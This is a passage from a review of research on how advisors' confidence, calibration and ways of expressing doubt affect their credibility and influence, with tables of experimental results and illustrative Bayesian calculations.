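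|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both named the right passenger | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could see his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The confident witness finished with a lower rating than the unsure one, although everything participants knew about his accuracy was in his favour. Distrusting him makes sense because he could easily have been wrong and may not be as lucky next time. People therefore care about more than the outcome, and they can check an advisor's reasons before any outcome is known.

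The loss was large, but 3.43 is well above the 2.67 that the confident witness scored in the first experiment after naming the wrong man. The comparison is rough, because the scores come from different groups at different stages, but it suggests that being right on weak evidence hurts a confident witness less than making an unexplained mistake.

The unsure witness's rating went from 4.03 to 4.10 after he turned out to be right about a passenger he had hesitated to name. Under these researchers' definition, he was poorly calibrated because he had doubted a correct answer. If people penalized every mismatch between confidence and accuracy, his rating should have fallen. Instead, they penalized overconfidence but not underconfidence. The commitment account explains this more easily than a general preference for calibration does, because a hesitant speaker makes only a weak commitment to the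 claim.

Other research on eyewitnesses is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. In experiments that Lebensfeld describes, people read about witnesses who had seen a crime in bad light, from far away or while drunk. This information lowered belief in highly confident witnesses more than in moderately confident ones, until people believed both about equally. Lebensfeld suspected that readers saw the confident witnesses as badly calibrated, and ran a new experiment to test this. The same pattern appeared, but the results didn't support her explanation, possibly because the information she gave about calibration didn't change how well calibrated participants thought the witnesses were.

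People can also be wrong about what counts as weak evidence. Some researchers argue that highly confident eyewitnesses are very likely to be accurate even after a poor view, if the line-up is fair and their confidence is recorded immediately. Jury instructions to this effect didn't remove readers' distrust of such witnesses, and expert testimony only reduced it. If those researchers are right, readers who trusted a confident witness less because of bad light were discounting good evidence.

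### Children and adults

To judge a speaker's calibration, a listener has to remember how sure the speaker was, find out whether the speaker was right and compare the two. In the four experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, published in 2011, both adults and children aged five and six used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only the adults judged speakers less credible when their confidence didn't match their accuracy.

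*Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with a physical task. A speaker said which of two blocks would make a machine play music, and either claimed to be certain or admitted to guessing. The other block then turned out to work better. Adults were more willing to rely again on a speaker who had admitted to guessing than on one who had claimed to be certain. Four-year-olds took account of the speaker's mistakes but not of whether the speaker had admitted to guessing, and three-year-olds showed little sign of tracking even the mistakes.

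To describe the adults' choices, Gelpí and colleagues needed a model in which learners estimate both how much a speaker knows and how well the speaker judges their own knowledge. They call the second "self-knowledge". In this model, a speaker who guesses wrong but admits to guessing is rated lower on knowledge and higher on self-knowledge. This could also help explain why the unsure witness in the twin experiment gained credibility after naming the wrong man.

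Other experiments suggest that children learn this earlier. The University of British Columbia (UBC, 2014) announced that children become wary of overconfident people by the age of five, after a study of 96 four- and five-year-olds. But the hesitant speakers in that study were right and the confident ones were wrong, so a child who ignored confidence and only counted mistakes would also prefer the hesitant speaker. A later study, described in UBC's *Young children prefer to learn from people who are consistently accurate*, found that four- and five-year-olds keep track of how well a person's confidence has matched their knowledge and accuracy.

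Researchers still disagree about the age at which children begin to use calibration. They agree much more about adults, and about the fact that even very young children respond to confidence. Two-year-olds already use gestures such as shrugs to decide whom to learn from, according to research that Gelpí and colleagues review. Children therefore seem to respond to confidence before they use calibration, which fits the presumption of calibration, under which people trust confidence first and evidence corrects that trust. This order is also compatible with the confidence heuristic in adults, who may still rely on confidence alone when they can't or don't compare it with a source's results.

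### How much a single revealed error can show

The participants in the witness and workplace experiments had very little to compare. They read a short story, an experimenter told them that a particular statement was false, and they could see how sure each speaker had been of it. People can evidently hold one confident mistake against a speaker, but that doesn't mean they can spot overconfidence in a long, mixed record like the one Price and Stone gave their students.

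Participants also learn of the mistake in the stories just before they judge the speaker again. Real advisees may hear about an outcome months later, when they no longer remember whether the advisor said "certainly" or "probably". Participants had no money or health at stake, although Sah and colleagues later found a similar penalty for confident errors when they paid people for accuracy. Most of the speakers expressed their confidence in words, and other experiments suggest that speakers can avoid the penalty when they show overconfidence through posture or tone of voice.

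An advisor may also have benefited from sounding sure by the time they are penalized for being wrong. In the experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, participants learned that the advice was bad only after they had followed the confident sender. Losing trust matters much less to someone who sells a house to a stranger and never sees the buyer again than to a doctor or a colleague, who will need that trust later.

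Even for advisors who do need repeat business, the penalty may be too small to make honesty pay. The ratings in *Speaker trustworthiness* allow a rough estimate. After one outcome, the confident witness averaged 4.79 if he was right and 2.67 if he was wrong, while the unsure witness averaged 4.10 either way. A witness who always sounds sure and is right with probability *q* can therefore expect a rating of

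4.79*q* + 2.67 × (1 − *q*) = 2.67 + 2.12*q*

This passes 4.10 when *q* is about 0.67. Someone who is right 70% of the time would do about as well by sounding certain (4.15) as by admitting doubt (4.10). Sounding certain would also make the listener more likely to trust them before the outcome was known. When listeners only choose whom to believe, a majority would side with the confident witness, on average, if he was right just over 53% of the time.

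The estimate combines two groups of people, each of whom saw one outcome about one detail, so the exact thresholds mean little. Further mistakes could add to the damage, as in the arithmetic for the 95% advisor. But an advisor deciding how sure to sound has to weigh the penalty for being wrong against the reward for being right. Both were large in these experiments, so a moderately accurate advisor can have little reason to stop exaggerating even when people punish confident mistakes severely.

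## Whether the advisee finds out who was right

An advisor loses credibility for a confident mistake only if the advisee hears about it. In the witness stories, participants learned of every mistake without having to do anything. Real clients may have to look up the outcome, pay for the information or wait years for it. In their photograph experiments, Sah and colleagues tested how confident advisors fare when feedback is free, when it costs something and when there is none.

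### Free feedback

In the first experiment, each of 184 participants had one advisor for ten photographs. The confident advisors claimed to be between 85% and 100% sure, and the unsure ones between 25% and 35%. For the first five photographs, participants saw the advisor's confidence and afterwards the stranger's real weight. Advisors who were wrong missed by two to four ten-pound bands, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so participants could not correct their advice by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. For the last five photographs, every advisor named the right band but gave no confidence level, and participants got no feedback. Sah and colleagues added this stage to see whether an advisor's early record still affected participants.

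The second experiment had 377 participants and only five photographs, all with confidence levels. Of these participants, 120 got free feedback. Accurate estimates earned lottery tickets for a $100 prize in both experiments. With free feedback, the average credibility ratings were:

| Advisor | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
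| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy mattered most, but among the advisors who were always wrong, the confident ones got clearly lower ratings in both experiments. The calibration hypothesis predicts this result, which is stronger evidence than the witness stories because participants could win a prize and saw the mistakes for themselves.

The evidence that people penalise underconfidence is weaker. In the first experiment, advisors who were right but unsure scored lower than confident ones. Sah and colleagues suggest that participants may have attributed the unsure advisors' correct answers to luck. In the second experiment, the difference was not statistically significant.

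Advisors who were right had more influence than those who were wrong, with an average weight of advice of 0.84 against 0.54 in the first experiment and 0.82 against 0.53 in the second. Confidence had no significant effect on the weight of advice in either experiment. A small effect could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size, but confident advisors had slightly less influence than unsure ones in the first experiment (0.67 against 0.71) and slightly more in the second (0.72 against 0.63).

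So when feedback was free, neither position in the dispute described what participants did with the advice. Advisors gained no extra influence by sounding sure, and when they were wrong, they lost no more influence for having sounded sure. The extra penalty for overconfidence appeared only in the ratings, so it should worry an advisor who needs a good reputation more than one who just wants people to follow the next piece of advice.

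The advisors who were always wrong also kept a surprising amount of influence. Their weight of advice was about 0.5, higher than the average of 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found for advisors with neutral descriptions. This is partly because participants hadn't seen any mistakes when they got advice on the first photograph. But in the first experiment, the wrong advisors' average was 0.50 over the first five photographs and 0.54 over all ten, so their influence didn't fall even after five misses in a row. The measure also counts a move away from the advice as positive, so some of this influence may have come from participants avoiding the advisor's answer.

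The ratings also allow a rough estimate of how accurate advisors must be before exaggerating their confidence helps them. If credibility rose in a straight line as accuracy went from 0% to 100%, the confident advisor would overtake the unsure one at about 65% accuracy in the first experiment and 81% in the second. The witness ratings gave a similar figure of 67%. But none of Sah and colleagues' advisors had a mixed record, so nobody knows whether credibility rises in a straight line.

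### Feedback that is missing or has a price

In the second experiment, another 131 participants got no feedback, and 126 could buy it. Before each photograph, buyers paid one lottery ticket to learn, once they had given their final estimate, how far off the advisor's answer was. The amount of influence that advisors had depended heavily on which group participants were in:

| Feedback | Weight of advice, confident advisor | Weight of advice, unsure advisor | Effect of being right |
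|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Large (0.82 if right, 0.53 if wrong) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | None (0.77 if right, 0.79 if wrong) |
| One ticket per photograph | 0.77 | 0.54 | Not significant |

Without feedback, participants moved almost all the way to a confident advisor's answer, whether or not it was right. They also rated confident advisors as more credible (3.54 versus 3.20). Both sides of the dispute predict these results.

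When feedback cost a ticket, participants bought it only 22% of the time. They bought it least often for confident advisors, an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 for unsure ones. With a confident advisor, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% with an unsure one. The advisor's accuracy did not affect how often people bought feedback. This is a serious problem for the calibration hypothesis in practice, because the penalty for overconfidence depends on people checking the advice, and overconfident advisors discourage them from doing so.

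Participants who never bought feedback relied heavily on confidence, with a weight of advice of 0.83 for confident advisors and 0.42 for unsure ones. Among those who bought some, the figures were almost identical, at 0.67 and 0.68. Feedback may have reduced their reliance on confidence, but Sah and colleagues caution that participants chose whether to buy it, so those who did may already have cared less about confidence.

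Declining to buy feedback wasn't necessarily careless. It cost one ticket, half the most a participant could earn on a photograph. It also arrived after the estimate was final, so it could only help with later photographs and was useless on the fifth, which was the last. People might check more if they expected to consult the same advisor for years. But the price can't explain why they checked confident advisors less, because it was the same for everyone.

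Ratings and influence diverged again when participants lacked feedback. Confident advisors who were always right scored 4.41 for credibility if participants could see their results and 3.54 if they couldn't. The presumption of calibration was therefore only partial in participants' ratings, which gave the advisors some credit for sounding sure but not full credit. Participants showed no such caution in using the advice. The same advisors had a weight of advice of 0.84 with feedback and 0.89 without it, which is not a significant difference. Sah and MacCoun (2011) had presented the research at a conference under the title *Unconvinced but Persuaded*.

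One reason could be that participants had no other advice to follow. Clients with several advisors or a good source of their own might act on their doubts. Sah and colleagues also point out that advisors can raise their credibility by offering evidence of their own accuracy, but the figures suggest that a confident, accurate advisor wouldn't gain any immediate influence by doing so.

The experiments have other limits. More than 90% of the participants were students, and the advisors were fictional. Each participant also dealt with only one advisor, so nobody had to choose between a confident advisor and a cautious one. The biggest limit is that the advisors were either always right or always wrong. A calibrated advisor who is 95% sure each time would get five answers in a row wrong in only about one of every 3.2 million sets of five (0.05⁵). The experiments therefore show how people respond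 to overconfidence that is almost impossible to miss.

### How many answers it takes to expose overconfidence

Most overconfident advisors are right much of the time. To see how long it would take to catch one, suppose that an advisor always claims to be 95% sure but is right 75% of the time. The advisee considers two possibilities, that the advisor is right 95% of the time or only 75% of the time, and begins by thinking them equally likely. (The calculations that follow are illustrations, and only the buying rates come from Sah and colleagues.)

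Each checked answer changes the odds. A mistake is five times as likely from an advisor who is right 75% of the time as from one who is right 95% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of overconfidence by five. A right answer is slightly less likely from the overconfident advisor, so it lowers them a little. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

| Checked answer | Odds of overconfidence multiplied by | Step in log odds |
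|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.75 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.79 | −0.236 |
| Wrong | 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5 | +1.609 |

Because the advisor is really right three times in four, the average step per checked answer is

0.75 × (−0.236) + 0.25 × 1.609 ≈ 0.225

If the advisee wants to be fairly sure before dropping the advisor, 20-to-1 odds are a reasonable target. Starting from even odds, the steps must add up to the logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. This takes

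2.996 ÷ 0.225 ≈ 13 checked answers

on average. The exact average is a little higher, because only a mistake can carry the total past the target and it usually overshoots. Luck also matters a good deal. Three mistakes in the first ten answers are enough to reach the target, but about one time in eighteen, this advisor will get the first ten all right and look better than ever.

The figure of thirteen answers assumes that the advisee checks every one. Sah and colleagues' participants bought feedback on confident advisors an average of 0.63 times out of five, or 12.6% of the time. At that rate, the advisor would give about 106 answers before the advisee had checked enough of them (13.3 ÷ 0.126). For someone who gets one recommendation a week, that would take about two years. If people checked this advisor as often as they checked the unsure ones, about 42 answers would be enough.

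Even the figure of 106 is misleading for any one advisee. The 35% of participants who bought any feedback on a confident advisor bought it about 1.8 times out of five, and at that rate they would expose the advisor after about 37 answers. The other 65% bought none, and would never expose the advisor if they continued that way.

Smaller exaggerations are much harder to detect. If the advisor who claims 95% is right 90% of the time, a mistake only doubles the odds of overconfidence, and a right answer barely changes them. The average step is then

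0.9 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) + 0.1 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.9 × (−0.054) + 0.1 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0207

and reaching 20-to-1 odds takes about 145 checked answers. At the buying rate for confident advisors, that comes to about 1,150 answers, or 22 years of weekly recommendations. An exaggeration this small matters mainly when a mistake would be very costly, but an advisee has almost no hope of noticing it from experience.

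These figures also assume that the advisee remembers every checked answer, weighs it correctly and starts out thinking the advisor is equally likely to be calibrated or overconfident. An advisee who starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that the advisor is overconfident needs about 23 checked answers, instead of 13, to catch the advisor who is right 75% of the time.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Price and Stone's students preferred an overconfident advisor even though they could see the outcomes. Sah and colleagues report that both advisors in that study were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and that the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to the moderate one's confidence. An advisor who claims 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time exaggerates by the same amount. An ideal advisee would need about 32 checked answers to reach 20-to-1 odds against this advisor,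 and the students had 24. By contrast, the overconfident advisors in Sah and colleagues' own study were wrong every time.

Sah and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the students had less reason to pay attention. They didn't have to predict the stocks themselves and apparently had no money at stake in their choice of advisor. If so, even free feedback can take too much effort to use.

Outside the laboratory, how much overconfidence hurts advisors also depends on the subject. Sah and colleagues expect it to backfire on weather forecasters and sports tipsters, who make definite predictions that anyone can check within days. They think it is less likely to backfire on political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, conditional or distant to check. On matters of opinion, there may be no agreed way to judge that the advice was wrong.

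### Judging an advisor by agreement

When outcomes are hard to check, advisees can still compare advice with their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. They attribute this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's reasons. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, reports that participants in that earlier work could tell good advice from poor advice, but gave both less weight than their own estimate.

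In one experiment, Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and then showed them another student's estimates. He paid them for accuracy but never told them the right answers. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave more weight to their own estimates than to the advice.

This can make the final answer less accurate. In his sample question, about when the Suez Canal opened, the participant estimates 1905 and the advisor estimates 1830. Moving 27% of the way toward the advisor's estimate would change the answer to about 1885. Moving halfway would give 1867 or 1868, within two years of the true date, 1869.

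Yaniv also found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate, so an advisor who disagreed strongly was at a disadvantage even when right. *Effects of Distance between Initial Estimates and Advice on Advice Utilization*, however, found that advice very close to the first estimate also got little weight. When the advice was close to their answer, people often kept the answer and took the advice as a sign that they had been right. The usual measure, weight of advice, can miss this effect because it is zero when an advisor makes someone surer of their answer without changing it. Woo similarly found that when the available information was ambiguous, people tended to become more confident in their own answer if a highly confident advisor agreed with them, and less confident if the advisor disagreed.

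Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form opinions of advisors quickly, and that advisors may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. This asymmetry is somewhat reasonable for advisors who claim near certainty. In the example above, an advisor who claims 95% needs about seven right answers to make up for one mistake (1.609 ÷ 0.236). But an advisee without feedback may believe an advisor has made a mistake just because the two of them disagree.

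### When agreement tracks accuracy

Judging advisors by agreement can work. On a question with two possible answers, an advisor and an advisee agree if both are right or both are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give a formula for how often this happens. If the advisee is right with probability *a*, the advisor is right with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability

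*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions, and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. The better advisor agrees more often, so counting agreements can help the advisee identify who is more accurate. But the difference is small, and it disappears if the advisee is only guessing, because someone who is right half the time will agree with every advisor half the time.

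This method is slow. An advisee who is right 70% of the time should agree on 60% of questions with the advisor who claims 95% and is right 75% of the time. The rate would be 68% if the advisor's claim were true. By the log odds, telling these rates apart at 20-to-1 odds would take about 212 answers, compared with 13 if the answers were checked.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use a more efficient method, the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. If you are certain of your answer and an advisor disagrees, the advisor is probably wrong, which is a reason to trust that advisor less in future. If you were close to guessing, you learn very little from the disagreement. People can use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback by giving more weight to agreement on questions where they feel sure.

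This can help a lot. Suppose the same advisee is 90% sure on half the questions and 50% sure on the other half, and is calibrated on both, so they are still right 70% of the time overall. If they count agreement only on the questions they are 90% sure about, they can reach 20-to-1 odds after about 71 answers instead of 212, which is still more than five times as many as with feedback.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn about advisors this way. They had 46 participants judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, and adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. After each judgment, participants heard advice from one of four virtual advisors, who were right 80% or 60% of the time. Two were always right when they said "I'm sure", while the other two were no more accurate when they sounded sure than when they didn't. All four sounded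 sure equally often, so participants couldn't just favour the most confident one. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

Over 500 trials, participants were more influenced by the accurate advisors and by those whose confidence matched their accuracy, even in the group without feedback. That group also rated these advisors as more competent, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment shows that people can learn something without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, it can't show that they learn equally well without it.

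The study also offers some hope to honest advisors whose clients never see results. If an advisor says "I'm sure" only when the answer is clear, clients will often be sure of the same answer and notice the agreement. An advisor who says it at random will sometimes contradict them on easy questions. But participants had hundreds of trials with immediate advice on a simple task, and few clients get nearly that much practice with a lawyer or doctor.

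People might also treat an advisor's confidence as feedback, learning which information to rely on by noticing when the advisor sounds sure. Woo tested this in two experiments and found only limited signs of it. On this evidence, advisees without feedback seem to learn more from their own confidence than from the advisor's.

### When agreement misleads

Counting agreements works only if the advisor and the advisee make different mistakes. Two investors who read the same newsletter may agree on nearly everything and be wrong together. Each will then take the other's agreement as evidence of good judgment, when it only shows that they share a source.

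Pescetelli and Yeung created this situation in a second experiment with another 46 people. They varied how often each advisor was right and, separately, how often each agreed with the participant's first answer. They expected participants to get about seven of every ten questions right.

| Advisor | Right | Agrees with participant | Participant's three mistakes that the advisor disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
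| Accurate, agrees often | 80% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Accurate, agrees less | 80% | 60% | 2.5 |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 60% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 60% | 60% | 1.5 |

The accurate advisor who agrees less is the most useful, because this advisor disputes most of the participant's mistakes. The inaccurate advisor who agrees often is the least useful and repeats nearly all of the participant's mistakes. Participants without feedback rated the advisors who agreed more as more competent, and their ratings showed no effect of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on whose advice influenced them, but agreement had a larger one.

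When participants found out who was right, accuracy became the main influence on their ratings, and advisors gained less by agreeing with them. Agreement still helped, even between advisors who were right equally often, so participants seem to have valued it for its own sake.

A third experiment tested whether people use their own confidence to judge advisors. All three advisors were right equally often and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant had been right and sure, one agreed more when the participant had been right but unsure, and one showed no such pattern. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more when they were sure, though its lead over the advisor who agreed more when they were unsure was not statistically significant. With feedback, they instead preferred the advisor who agreed more when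 they were unsure, which makes sense because that is when they most needed help.

Pescetelli and Yeung also used computer simulations to see how these habits would affect a larger group whose members advise one another. When members made independent judgments, they came to trust the more accurate members more, even without feedback. Members who shared a bias came to trust one another more than they trusted outsiders, but only without feedback. The simulations show what could happen if everyone had these habits, but real groups have other ways to find out who is right.

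*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments, using perceptual and general knowledge tasks, in which participants chose their advisor after some experience with each one. When feedback was available, participants overwhelmingly chose an accurate advisor over one who tended to agree with them. Without feedback, they leaned towards advisors who agreed with them, but individuals differed widely in how they chose.

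An overconfident advisor is therefore safest with a client who already shares the mistaken belief and doesn't check it. The client will take each confident mistake for a correct answer, and so may become surer of the belief. An advisor who knows what the client thinks can also bring this about on purpose. Pescetelli and Yeung note that advisors may deliberately frame their opinions to suit the person they are advising. An honest advisor who tells the same client that the belief is wrong will look less competent until someone checks.

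## How confidence and doubt are expressed

People don't always hold overconfidence against someone when they find out about it. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013), a sequel to the 2012 status studies, reports three new studies in which group members got clear, objective information about how well people had performed. Overconfident people had higher status before the information came out, and afterwards their status was no lower than that of people who had judged themselves accurately.

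The findings of the group studies are hard to reconcile with the calibration hypothesis, and they conflict with the witness experiments, in which people penalised exposed overconfidence. Elizabeth Tenney, who had run several of the witness experiments, later worked with Anderson, Moore and two other researchers to find out why the results differed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), they pointed out that the witnesses had stated their confidence in words, whereas people in the group studies had mostly shown it through tone of voice and posture.

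### Words compared with voice and posture

In one experiment, 444 online participants guessed emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose between a confident partner and a cautious one for a second round, knowing that the average of their own and their partner's scores would determine their chances in a $50 draw.

Half the participants read what each candidate thought of his score in a practice round. The confident candidate called his performance "excellent" and claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, while the cautious one thought he had probably scored below average. The other participants watched videos of about 30 seconds in which the candidates only gave background information, such as where they were from. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the chairs beside him, looked up at the interviewer and spoke in a confident voice. The cautious one leaned forward,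 looked down and spoke softly.

Participants rated both candidates and chose one. After learning that both candidates had scored below average in the practice round, they rated them and chose again.

Tenney and her colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task (guessing ages), with female candidates, and with students who met the candidates in person for a minute instead of watching a video. The students learned that both candidates' scores were average, not below average. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the confident candidate:

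| Version | Words, before results | Words, after results | Voice and posture, before | Voice and posture, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (444 people) | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Guessing ages (201) | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Female candidates (311) | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Meeting in person (256) | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

Every time, confident candidates who had made their claims in words lost their majority, while those who had only looked and sounded confident kept almost all of it.

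It would be natural to conclude that participants forgave the confident posture. The ratings from the first experiment, on a scale from 1 to 6, suggest something slightly different:

| Candidate | Before results | After results | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in words | 4.39 | 2.80 | −1.59 |
| Cautious in words | 3.19 | 3.19 | 0 |
| Confident in voice and posture | 4.12 | 2.82 | −1.30 |
| Cautious in voice and posture | 3.07 | 2.45 | −0.62 |

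The two confident candidates ended up with nearly identical ratings, so participants did mark down the one with the confident posture. He stayed ahead of the candidate who had looked timid because that candidate's rating fell too. By contrast, a candidate who had said he probably did badly kept his full rating when he turned out to be right.

The confident candidate's lead shrank by 1.59 points when the candidates expressed confidence or doubt in words and by 0.68 when they used voice and posture. The cautious candidate's ratings account for about two thirds of the difference between those figures, and for about 85% of it with female candidates. The confident candidate's ratings account for most of the difference only in the face-to-face version, where they fell by 0.89 points after the candidate made a claim in words and by 0.41 after the candidate showed confidence in person.

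These experiments therefore provide at least as much evidence that stating a doubt protects an advisor as that a confident manner does. They always compared two candidates who used the same form of expression, but a client might have to choose between an advisor who looks sure and one who openly admits a doubt. Comparing ratings across groups suggests that after a bad result, clients would prefer the advisor who admits a doubt in the first three experiments (3.19 against 2.82 in the first) but the one who looks sure in the face-to-face experiment (4.33 against 4.13). This is only a rough guide, because no participant faced that choice.

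### Plausible deniability

Tenney and her colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, meaning that people can deny having made a claim because nobody can prove they made it. A loud voice could mean that someone is 60% sure or 95% sure, and it may not be clear what they are sure about. If a project fails, a colleague can plausibly say that the person never claimed to be confident about it, unless the person had said "I'm certain this will work."

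A simpler explanation is that people find a confident manner so attractive that they overlook mistakes. The remaining three experiments tested the deniability explanation, and two of them could also distinguish between the two explanations.

In experiment 3, with 462 people, both candidates responded to their poor scores by claiming that they had expected them and had never been confident. Participants rated how believable each candidate was from 1 to 6. The candidate who had shown confidence through voice and posture scored 3.63, compared with 2.33 for the one who had put it into words. Confidence was therefore easier to deny when it hadn't been stated, but the experiment can't show that this is why people treat the two kinds of confidence differently.

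Experiment 4 provides better evidence because every participant saw the same two videos. In one, a man nodded as he answered questions on a tablet. In the other, a man moved his head from side to side and hesitated. The researchers told some participants that the men were doing the emotion-guessing practice round, and told the others that the men were rating products online. Afterwards, all participants learned that both men had scored below average at guessing emotions.

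The confident man's loss of support depended on how the video was explained, which suggests that people don't simply forgive a confident manner. Among the 536 participants in the main analysis, support for him fell from 83% to 47% when his behaviour was said to be about the task he failed, and from 77% to 63% when it was said to be about something else.

When the confident man's confidence was about the failed task, he lost his advantage but didn't clearly fall behind. His average rating was 2.84 and the cautious man's was 3.00, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the experiments with words, taking away deniability in this way had clearly reversed the ratings.

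The comparison also has a problem, because a man who looks confident while rating products hasn't shown overconfidence about guessing emotions, so participants may have seen nothing to forgive. Experiment 5, the only one in the series about advisors, partly answered this objection.

In one study, 302 students played managers and watched five-second clips in which two employees each recommended two business decisions. One employee was confident about both decisions, while the second was confident about one and hesitant about the other. Some students heard the employees and also read a statement of how confident each one was, some only watched the clips with sound, and some watched them without sound. The students then learned that each employee had made one good decision and one disastrous one.

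| What students saw | Confident advisor better at the job, before | After | Believed the confident advisor on a further decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and a written statement | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Sound only | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| No sound | 73% | 56% | 57% |

With the sound on, the confident advisor got little protection from conveying his confidence through a firm voice without saying how sure he was. Students could hear which decision he was confident about, and most preferred to believe his cautious rival next time. Using tone instead of words is therefore not enough to avoid the penalty, because the listener also has to be unsure what the advisor was confident about.

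Students who watched without sound still rated the confident advisor as surer of his decisions than the cautious one (4.91 against 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6). They noticed his confidence but didn't rate him below the cautious advisor when one of the decisions failed, which supports the deniability explanation. But students who heard him thought he had been even surer (5.32). When the researchers adjusted for differences in perceived confidence, the gap between the silent version and the one with a written statement was no longer significant. The confident advisor may have been protected partly because students who couldn't hear him perceived less confidence.

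The silent confident advisor also did less well than the candidates in the earlier experiments. His final competence rating was 3.50, almost the same as his rival's 3.53, and his 56% majority could easily be due to chance. Across the series, there is good evidence that confidence hurts a person's standing more when others can connect it to a claim that failed. The evidence is less consistent on whether an overconfident person who avoids that connection keeps an advantage over rivals or only matches them.

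This largely reconciles the 2013 group studies with the witness experiments. Tenney and colleagues found no sign that the kind of overconfidence mattered. Participants reacted in much the same way to candidates who wrongly placed themselves above other people and to a confident advisor who was too sure of his decisions. The different kinds of overconfidence in the status studies and the advice studies therefore probably don't explain the conflicting results.

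Advisors have other ways to make their confidence hard to disprove. In Roddel's (2018) article *Sidestepping the pitfalls of overconfidence with plausible deniability*, Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, suggests making bold claims about the future, which nobody can disprove at the time, or discrediting whoever reports the mistake. He contrasts these with a coach who boasts that the team will go unbeaten, because a single defeat proves the coach wrong. The experiments didn't test these strategies, which rely on the same ambiguity. An AI assistant's fluent, assured prose might also rely on it when the assistant doesn't say how confident it is in any particular claim.

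Familiarity may reduce the advantage. Tenney and her colleagues suggest that friends and coworkers can read someone's manner better because they have seen it vary across situations. A client who has worked with an advisor for years may know that the advisor always sounds confident. Consultants, job applicants and politicians mostly deal with people who have no such history with them.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the advisor

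A calibrated advisor often has to admit doubt, and can do so in more than one way. Someone who says "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" admits that the Cubs could easily lose, but seems to know the odds. Someone who says "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" may mean the same thing, but sounds less well informed.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, examined these two kinds of doubt separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six studies, online participants predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. For each game they received advice, supposedly from a different person each time. The researchers took all the advice from well-calibrated betting markets, so it was good regardless of how they worded it. Across the series, participants also made predictions about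 stocks and weather, according to LSJ's *Confident advisers valued over certain ones*.

Participants rated how persuasive the advice was, and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). Long extracts in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who makes population projections, give the results for different wordings:

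| Wording | Rating compared with "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance…" | Higher |
| "I am X% confident that…" | Same |
| A range, such as 197 to 217 points in a basketball game | Not lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |

When advisors began with "I am not sure but", their ratings dropped considerably. In one study, beginning with "I am very confident that" raised them. Participants were as likely to follow uncertain advice as certain advice, so the ratings and the decisions mostly agreed, though not in the photograph experiments by Sah and colleagues.

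Participants' objection to "probably" is hard to explain, because they accepted uncertainty expressed both with a number (a 57% chance) and without one ("more likely to win"). They may have taken "probably" as the advisor's own hedge and "more likely" as a comparison between the teams, but the studies don't settle this.

In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisors. When one predicted an outcome outright and the other gave an approximate percentage, between 82% and 84% chose the one who gave the percentage, regardless of the order in which the advisors appeared. This looks like the opposite of Price and Stone's result.

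The studies compared different kinds of advice, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Both of Price and Stone's advisors gave probabilities, and students preferred the one whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a prediction stated as certain, which anyone who follows sport would find hard to believe. People could easily distrust a guarantee and still prefer "90%" to "60%".

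Another of the 2018 results supports this explanation. In a laboratory study, participants' preference for uncertain advice over certain advice grew as the stated probability rose from near 50%.

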